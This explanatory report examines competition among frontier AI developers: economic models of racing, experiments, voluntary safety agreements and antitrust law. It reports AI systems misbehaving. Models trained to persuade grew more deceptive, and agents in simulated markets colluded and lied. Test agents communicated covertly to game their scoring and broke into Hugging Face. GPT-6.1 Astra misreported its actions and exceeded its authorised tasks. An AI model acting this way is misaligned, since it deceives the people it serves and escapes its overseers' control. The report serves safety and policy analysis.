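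If racing instead carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points rather than 69. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent, though Gan argues that the chance should be higher in a world where AI takes off at full speed. When the chance is below about 12 percent, developers would race faster than the assumed 50 percent even without a prize, because the danger gives them too little reason to slow down. No strength of contest would then make them choose exactly 50 percent.

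The assumed length of the takeoff also matters. If it takes less than about 13 months at full speed, the 50 percent figure again cannot be an equilibrium. Gan finds that developers then spend as much as possible on research, with the strength of the contest held fixed. The gap between racing and a common rule remains large in these cases, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

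Gan's most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If developers learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and they would not slow down even under a common rule.

### Where the models disagree, and what could be measured

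Models of how the number of developers affects racing differ on where a newcomer gets its resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total among all firms, while Gan gives each new developer its own computing power. In Gan's model, if the total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many developers there are, each new one makes the others race harder. If every developer adds its own hazard, each may race less hard as the field grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Data on chip purchases and hiring could show whether new developers expand the industry or mostly take resources from existing ones.

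The models also disagree about how rivals respond when one company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to caution should lead competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps regardless of the outcome, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main example lies exactly on the boundary. Rivals' training budgets and release dates after Anthropic's recent delay could provide some evidence, but one delay isn't enough to tell whether they were responding to Anthropic or carrying out decisions they had already made.

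The economic models all depend on the value of being first, which none measures. Choi and colleagues expect early developers to benefit from user data, better AI for doing research, and customers' reluctance to switch. They also cite work suggesting that data may give little advantage in some markets. Researchers could track how many customers a developer keeps after a rival matches its AI model, and whether a few months' lead in one generation of AI models carries over to the next. They could also give the same safety tests to different companies' AI models, since those that fail on the same cases are more likely to share the flaws that make a race to the bottom worse.

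The models reach different conclusions about transparency because only some of them let companies react to each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams may take more risks when they know more about their relative positions. In their model, teams choose their precautions once, so no team can reward a rival for slowing down or respond when it speeds up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing is possible because companies can respond to each other. Embedded evaluators could measure how long a company's internal progress takes to become visible to its rivals, and how quickly those rivals could change their plans.

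A common rule on speed has little value unless delay improves safety, so whether it does is the most important question. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety improves at a steady rate whatever the companies do, and Gan assumes that it grows with time and with spending on research. Neither has data on the actual rate. A developer could measure part of it by keeping a model's capabilities fixed while its safety researchers work on that model for several months. Outside evaluators would record how often dangerous failures occur at the start and after each month. They would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

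## How people, companies and AI models behave under competitive pressure

Economic models assume that competitors work out their best strategy and follow it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested what people do in practice. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and had them race in pairs.

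### A race between pairs of people

Each participant played a company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each choice also earned points:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe earned 1.4 more points, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

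A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all the points from the race, while losers faced no setback. For a winner who chose Unsafe every time, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Choosing it half the time halved that chance.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent in each of the other two. The results did not support either of Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 and that people who liked gambling would take more risks in the race. One possible reason is that a tiny lead wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win and carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, even in the most dangerous group. Playing this way earns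 about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

The rival's last move mattered more. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose it in the next round were about 2.4 times as high. Among participants who had just played Safe themselves, the odds were about 1.9 times as high in the main analysis and 1.3 times as high in the preregistered analysis, where the increase was not quite statistically significant.

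The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of switching to Unsafe by about a quarter, so people who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

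Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to fear of falling behind, but the payoffs could explain it more simply. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of winning could collect an extra 1.4 points each round at no risk. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. A comparison group could race toward a fixed target without a rival. The most useful result is that participants tended to copy their rival's last move, which suggests that one developer's visible caution could make others more careful, as in the assurance game.

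### Language models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens to language models when their makers train them to win customers, votes or attention. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to be truthful.

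For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then picked a favourite as each of 20 people with different life stories. El and Zou trained the first model on the more popular version and the reasoning behind it. In a variant called text feedback, the first model also learned to predict what the simulated audience would think of both versions. El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new items for each task, and used GPT-4o to look for false or unsupported claims.

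With text feedback, the results were:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

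Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned the material. In another, a post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The figures in the paper's abstract look larger because they are relative increases. For instance, the 188.6 percent rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 percent gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent.

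In sales, the increase was three or four messages in a thousand. El and Zou averaged three runs of the GPT-4o check, not three rounds of training, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. They also repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by facts such as age, education and income. Populist rhetoric and false sales claims increased again, but on average election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

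The gains in persuasion carried over to people in the one case El and Zou tested. Human judges preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

*Moloch's Bargain* is good evidence that training a model to please an audience can make it less honest. It is weaker evidence about the effect of rivalry, because a monopolist that wanted to sell more would have reason to train its model in much the same way. Researchers could separate the effect of rivalry from that of pleasing an audience by training one model to beat a competitor's pitch and another to persuade customers who have no alternative seller.

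### AI agents as competitors

AI agents can also behave badly in a market without being trained to win there. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Each agent started with $500 and instructions to make a profit. The instructions did not require honesty or encourage deception.

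About one email in eight contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. False claims were the most common. In one email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3 for water.

Like the people in the race experiment, the agents tended to reciprocate. Receiving a dishonest or otherwise misaligned email multiplied the odds of a misaligned reply by 1.65. Running low on stock multiplied the odds of sending a misaligned email by 1.58, but a business without competitors can also run low on stock. More capable models behaved no worse than weaker ones.

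*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of rivalry. It simulated an online market in which AI sellers faced higher fees, debt or a price war. Warranties reduced deception almost to zero when the pressure came from fees or debt. In a price war, sellers with warranties deceived buyers about as much as sellers who had only their reputations at stake. A safeguard that works under ordinary financial pressure may therefore fail when competitors are cutting prices.

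Standards can also fall without anyone deciding to lower them. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competing for contracts drifted toward deceptive strategies without being prompted to deceive. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), some agents began producing shorter and less accurate work without being told how the market would pay them. These simulations give reason to worry about AI agents that buy and sell, but they don't show how a company decides whether to delay a release.

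### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. They were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it.

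OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several causes for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Earlier training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and the agents rarely gave up. Their 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also left out monitoring that it used elsewhere. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. One team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the agents' message board.

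OpenAI does not list competition among the causes, but a company has little reason to admit that it rushed. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their work did not cover the company's own investigation or planned remedies, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The report therefore explains what the agents did much better than it explains why managers had left the tests unmonitored.

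Competition may have contributed, since a company racing its rivals has a reason to use less computing power for monitoring and to restart tests soon after an outage. But a developer without rivals could also overlook a warning or trust a faulty barrier. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards partly to find out what the models could do, which any developer might want to know.

AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports a similar problem at Anthropic, where three models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, but they also train and test their models in similar ways, so either competition or shared methods could explain the similar accidents. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone won't prevent more such incidents as agents become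 more capable. If they are right, removing competition would not solve the problem by itself, although it could give developers more time to work on it.

### Why OpenAI slowed down

After the breach, OpenAI immediately stopped some research in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. The two-week training pause described earlier applied to models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the breach, rapid research progress, and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

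The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts cited by Fortune (2026) estimate that the computing power used to investigate the breach cost between $4 million and $15 million, but the cost of the delay is unknown. Work on customer products continued.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, OpenAI would have kept going at full speed, so its decision to stop is evidence against the view that competition always prevents restraint. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. The agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and another attack could have brought lawsuits or driven away customers. A monopolist would have had much the same reasons, apart from the fear of losing customers to a rival.

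Anthropic soon announced its own pause. This could be an example of a race to the top, but Anthropic was also responding to intrusions by its own models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the new model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar".

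Competition may have helped cause the fault. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the new model was less "lazy" when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also unusually persistent. Customers want an agent that finishes the job, so companies competing for them have a reason to train for persistence. But a company without competitors would also want a useful product, and it is technically hard to make a model persistent while keeping it from taking unauthorised actions.

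Competition may also have encouraged OpenAI to cancel the release, because a business that finds its AI agent has lied about its work or exceeded its permissions can switch to another supplier. The decision fits the earlier point that customers reward reliability more than protection against catastrophe.

Public pressure is another plausible cause. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the decision followed months of scrutiny, including over an OpenAI model's breach of an Australian health database. Altman had just endorsed calls for a slowdown. On September 20, another OpenAI model had got around its restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted some work with its most powerful models.

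The cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been especially useful for publicity, so it is more convincing evidence of restraint than a published promise. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an improvement rather than its whole place in the market.

### Shortened tests, and how to recognise rivalry

If a company cut its safety tests short because a rival was about to release a model, that would be more direct evidence of a race to the bottom. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers only days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. The Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI staff squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about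 a week to meet a launch date. GPT-4o launched one day before Google's developer conference, but this doesn't prove that Google's plans determined the date.

Both reports relied heavily on anonymous insiders. Going by their accounts, commercial deadlines probably shortened testing, but neither report links this to a particular release by a rival. A company may also hurry to please investors or to meet its own schedule.

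After the Hugging Face breach, METR said that to find the causes of such incidents, independent investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff, according to The Decoder. They could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Most of these methods would reveal technical causes. To find out whether rivalry played a part, investigators would need to ask who decided to leave out a safeguard and read what that person wrote about cost and deadlines at the time.

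Before setting a release date, developers could also record how long they plan to test each model. Suppose a company normally completes 28 of 30 planned days of testing, but only 18 when a rival releases a model unexpectedly. If this happened repeatedly, it would be strong evidence that competition shortens testing. If the company instead missed as many days when its rivals released nothing, poor planning would be a better explanation. Unexpected releases are the most informative because companies often schedule launches around the same conferences and seasons, and those deadlines could also shorten testing.

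The same records could show what causes restraint. An investigator could check whether a company was more willing to delay a flawed model when its rivals were also delaying theirs, and whether it resumed work early when one of them moved ahead.

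## What voluntary agreements have achieved

OpenAI acted alone when it paused training and shelved a model, but developers can also promise one another, or a government, to take the same precautions. Courts don't directly enforce these promises, so they last only while each company has its own reasons to keep them.

### What a promise needs in order to hold

Those reasons can exist even in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, if the developers play it repeatedly. Suppose two developers have promised to be careful and earn 3 points each per round. One that secretly goes fast earns 4. When its rival notices, the rival goes fast too, and both earn 2 from then on. Let δ be the probability, after each round, that another will follow. If the rival takes *k* rounds to notice, keeping the promise pays when

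δ*ᵏ* ≥ ½.

δ has to be at least 50 percent with a delay of one round, and this minimum rises to about 94 percent with a delay of 12 rounds because the cheater collects its extra point for much longer. A developer that expects to win the race within a few months has little to lose in later rounds, so it may cheat even if its rivals would notice quickly.

An agreement like this needs terms clear enough that members know what counts as a breach, and a way to detect breaches soon after they happen. The penalty for a breach must also outweigh what the company gains from it. In the example, the only penalty is that the other developer stops being careful. Customers benefit when a price-fixing cartel collapses this way, but the collapse of a safety agreement puts the public in more danger. A penalty that falls only on the cheater, such as a higher insurance premium, avoids this problem.

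A voluntary agreement needs few enough members that each can watch the others and expects them to react if it cheats. But it must also include every developer that could cause a disaster, because one careless developer outside it can account for most of the risk.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

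Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They then looked for evidence, in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, that each had done what it promised. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, Anthropic second with 80, and Apple last with 13. Some promises fared much better than others:

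| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Test for all the listed kinds of risk | 2 of 16 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

Describing what a model can do also helps to sell it. Companies showed much less evidence of work that customers rarely see. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

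A company could act on a commitment and still score low if it did not publish what it had done. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and publishing details of security measures could help thieves. Some scores are too high. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they had no models that produce them.

The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fit the commitments better.

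The 2023 commitments did badly against the four requirements. The terms were so vague that two researchers independently scoring the companies disagreed on about a quarter of their answers. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with the child-safety organisation Thorn, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Nobody monitored compliance, and the commitments set no penalty for breaking them. The 16 signatories also had little in common, since some of them mostly used other companies' models.

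### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and four more signed later. This promise was easier to check because anyone can see whether a document exists. The deadline was the next AI summit, in February 2025, which probably explains the rush of frameworks that month. Zhu found frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories.

The companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. Outsiders can hardly check whether they keep this promise. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Almost none of the frameworks gave a number for how much risk the company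 would accept, so a company can always argue that it has stayed below its threshold.

These grades measure the quality of the documents, so a company could score badly and still have kept its promise to publish. The Seoul commitments were an improvement on the 2023 ones in clarity and visibility, at least for publication, but not in penalties. A signatory that published nothing risked bad publicity, and several evidently accepted that risk.

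### What rivals tell each other

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

The six Forum members averaged 74 percent in the scoring by Wang and colleagues, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep their commitments, so it may have contributed to its members' higher scores. But its members include most of the leading American developers, which had more reason to do this work even without the Forum.

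A developer loses almost nothing by warning its rivals about a new jailbreak, and it gains when they do the same. It has much more to lose by telling them that an unreleased model broke out of a test, because the news could reveal how advanced the model is and lead to lawsuits. The members exchange information privately, so outsiders can't judge how often they share that kind of news.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

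President Trump and six executives signed the Accord on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Under the Accord, each company should have four layers of control:

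1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team. Its members check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator. This person or organisation independently assesses whether the controls work.
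4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which raises questions under antitrust law. They added that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

Several executives attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. The missing signatures from Microsoft and Amazon matter most, because both companies train large models and signed the 2023 commitments.

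The Accord sets no penalties, and its wording makes a breach hard to identify. Connor Martin examines it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He used to negotiate agreements for the US government's Committee on Foreign Investment, and the law required those agreements to be verifiable and enforceable. In the Accord, the AI executives wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and used "will" only for their promise to keep meeting.

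Critics quoted in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* also say that the Accord leaves terms such as "alignment" undefined and contains nothing about the pace of development. In Gan's model, audits of this kind do not slow a race. Business Standard notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and test, and none of the four layers requires it to publish the results.

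On October 4, Trump announced a task force on AI, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). On October 15, the task force adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers to assess risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control of AI models (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

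The Accord got its first deadlines on December 3, when the task force met the six companies. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In the White House statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories "committed" to having the standards in place, which is firmer wording than the Accord's. The first board review is also due by the end of January, but the companies only "will aim" to meet that date.

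### The case for companies policing themselves

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His administration mainly argues that the United States must stay ahead of China and that heavy regulation would slow it down. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits him with an order to protect AI companies from the cost of complying with differing state laws. Trump also argues that the FBI and the Department of Justice already provide regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks took the Accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

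Voluntary standards have advantages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies can try different ways of meeting them and can pursue goals other than staying out of court. Companies can also replace a bad voluntary standard faster than Congress can amend a bad law.

The companies also have a commercial reason to keep their promises. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, argues that people will use AI more if they trust the companies that make it. Huang made much the same argument at the White House.

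But companies share much of the benefit of this trust. Suppose a thorough audit costs one company $60 million and maintains public confidence in AI, which protects $180 million in future sales spread evenly across six companies. The company that pays protects only $30 million of its own sales, so it would rather leave auditing to the others. If all six audit, each pays $60 million and protects $180 million of its own sales. All six would therefore gladly sign an agreement to audit, but each would still save money by doing less than it promised.

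The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. Mehta explains that existing law lets it treat the broken promise as deception. The FTC would have trouble proving that a company broke a promise about what it "should" do. A missed December deadline would be easier to prove, because a company either has an outside auditor on December 31 or it doesn't. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force, so he would know about a missed deadline. But to act on it, he would have to sue a company that his own administration trusts to police itself.

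### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

The chemical industry tried to restore public trust after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. At the end of the decade its American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes. All members had to adopt the codes, but they assessed their own progress.

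In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the programme with other chemical companies, adjusting for each plant's size and products. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it required.

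The programme may have done better on accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found fewer accidents at members' plants than at comparable ones. An accident stops production and injures a company's own workers, so it costs the company more than routine pollution does. For the same reason, the Accord may do more to prevent embarrassing break-ins by AI agents than to reduce risks that fall mostly on outsiders.

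American nuclear operators went further after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees describes its methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Teams that include staff from other companies' plants regularly spend days inspecting each plant and interviewing the people who run it. INPO then grades the plant, and chief executives learn one another's grades at a yearly meeting. The grades aren't public, but the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums.

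The operators cared about one another's plants because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. But peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. The industry's safety record improved a great deal over these years, but the regulator had also become stricter, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed.

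| Agreement | Clear terms? | Who sees a breach? | Cost of a breach | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Mostly vague | Nobody has the job | Bad publicity | 16, many not at the frontier |
| Seoul, 2024 | Clear on publishing, vague on stopping | Anyone, for publishing | Bad publicity | 20 |
| Accord, 2026 | Clear dates, undefined standards | The company's auditor and board | Bad publicity, perhaps an FTC case | 6, without Microsoft and Amazon |
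| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Written codes | Mainly the company itself | Expulsion, in theory | More than 100 |
| INPO | Detailed standards | Inspectors and rival executives | Higher premiums, peer pressure, action by the regulator | Every US nuclear operator |

Bhopal and Three Mile Island each damaged the reputation of a whole industry, so shared reputation can't explain why INPO, the nuclear industry's program, was stricter than the chemical industry's. INPO's inspectors could identify a careless company, and its penalties fell on that company alone. The regulator could close a plant whose managers ignored INPO's inspectors.

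Frontier AI has some of the same advantages. There are fewer frontier AI companies than there were nuclear operators, and a disaster caused by one could bring public anger and strict laws on the rest. Embedded evaluators could do the work of INPO's inspectors. But no federal regulator can shut down a dangerous training run the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down Peach Bottom, and insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks instead of pricing them.

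AI developers also compete much harder than nuclear operators did. Most operators sold electricity in separate regions at prices that state officials approved, so they could admit faults to one another without losing customers and could usually recover the cost of safety work through their prices. An AI developer that shows a rival its problems may lose both customers and secrets. Peer inspection is therefore likely to achieve less in AI, even with a regulator behind it.

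### How to tell whether the Accord is working

The deadlines provide an early test, but a company can meet them by hiring an auditor and giving it little access. The contracts will be more informative, because they should show whether auditors can examine internal models and talk to staff freely, and whether the company can dismiss an auditor who criticises it. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators before they signed, so new auditors at companies that had made no such promise would be better evidence of the Accord's influence.

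The minimum standards due in January should be precise enough for two auditors to reach the same verdict on the same company. If each company writes its own standards and outsiders cannot tell whether it has met them, the Accord will repeat the main fault of the 2023 commitments.

Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the Accord. If they adopt the same controls at the same time as the signatories, the cause is more likely to be new state laws, lawsuits or worried customers. If the signatories move clearly ahead of them, the Accord probably deserves some of the credit.

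The most convincing evidence of whether the Accord works would come from a company failing an audit. Suppose an auditor finds, a few weeks before an important release, that a company's monitoring does not work. The Accord would be working if the board delayed the release until the company fixed the problem, and if the other signatories pressed a board that refused. It would be failing if the release went ahead and the public learned of the audit only after an accident.

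## Antitrust law and the danger of protecting incumbents

Signatories of the White House Accord could be breaking the law if they pressed another signatory to hold back a model. American antitrust law prohibits rivals from deciding together what to sell, at what price and when. An agreement between AI developers to slow down could violate this law even if all of them sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster.

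### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court applies these words only to unreasonable restraints. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that judges have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable. Agreements between rivals to fix prices, rig bids, divide markets or restrict output are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without asking whether they did any harm. Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing how much they harm competition against how much they promote it.

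A slowdown agreement looks like a restriction on output, because customers get less capable models or get them later. Holland & Knight's lawyers doubt that any safety justification could save an agreement that a court classifies this way, so developers would have to argue for the rule of reason. According to Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, courts have applied that rule to output restrictions when they had little experience with the type of arrangement, or when the product could not exist unless competitors agreed on something. Sports leagues are the usual example of the second situation, since nobody can sell a season of hockey without common rules. AI developers can each build and sell a model without their rivals' consent, so they would have to argue that courts have little experience with slowdown agreements.

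Section 1 applies only to agreements. A developer that pauses alone does not violate it, and neither do rivals that see the pause and independently copy it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough on its own to get a lawsuit past its first stage. The race to the top is therefore lawful, but developers take on legal risk when they make promises to one another.

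The Department of Justice, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue over antitrust violations, and the Department can also bring criminal charges. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their loss. Suppose several AI companies agreed to a delay that made 20 million subscriptions worth $2 a month less for six months. The loss would be $240 million and the award would be $720 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

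### Safety as a defence

Courts have mostly refused to accept safety as an excuse for limiting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court would not consider whether this was true. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was harmful.

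In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington refused new cases until the city paid them more. They argued that better pay would give their clients a better defence, but the Court still held the boycott illegal per se.

Under the rule of reason, developers could argue that an agreement gives their customers a more reliable product. But if the agreement also makes criminals less likely to use a model to make a biological weapon, the benefit goes mostly to people who aren't customers. A judge may have to ignore that benefit, even though preventing harm to outsiders is the best argument for a common rule.

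Courts have good reason not to excuse a cartel for serving some other public goal, because every cartel would then claim to serve one. Congress can instead decide when such a goal justifies limiting competition. Competitors may lobby together for a law, and a developer that obeys a legal limit on the pace of development has not agreed to anything with its rivals. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to private agreements on pace, but not to a statute.

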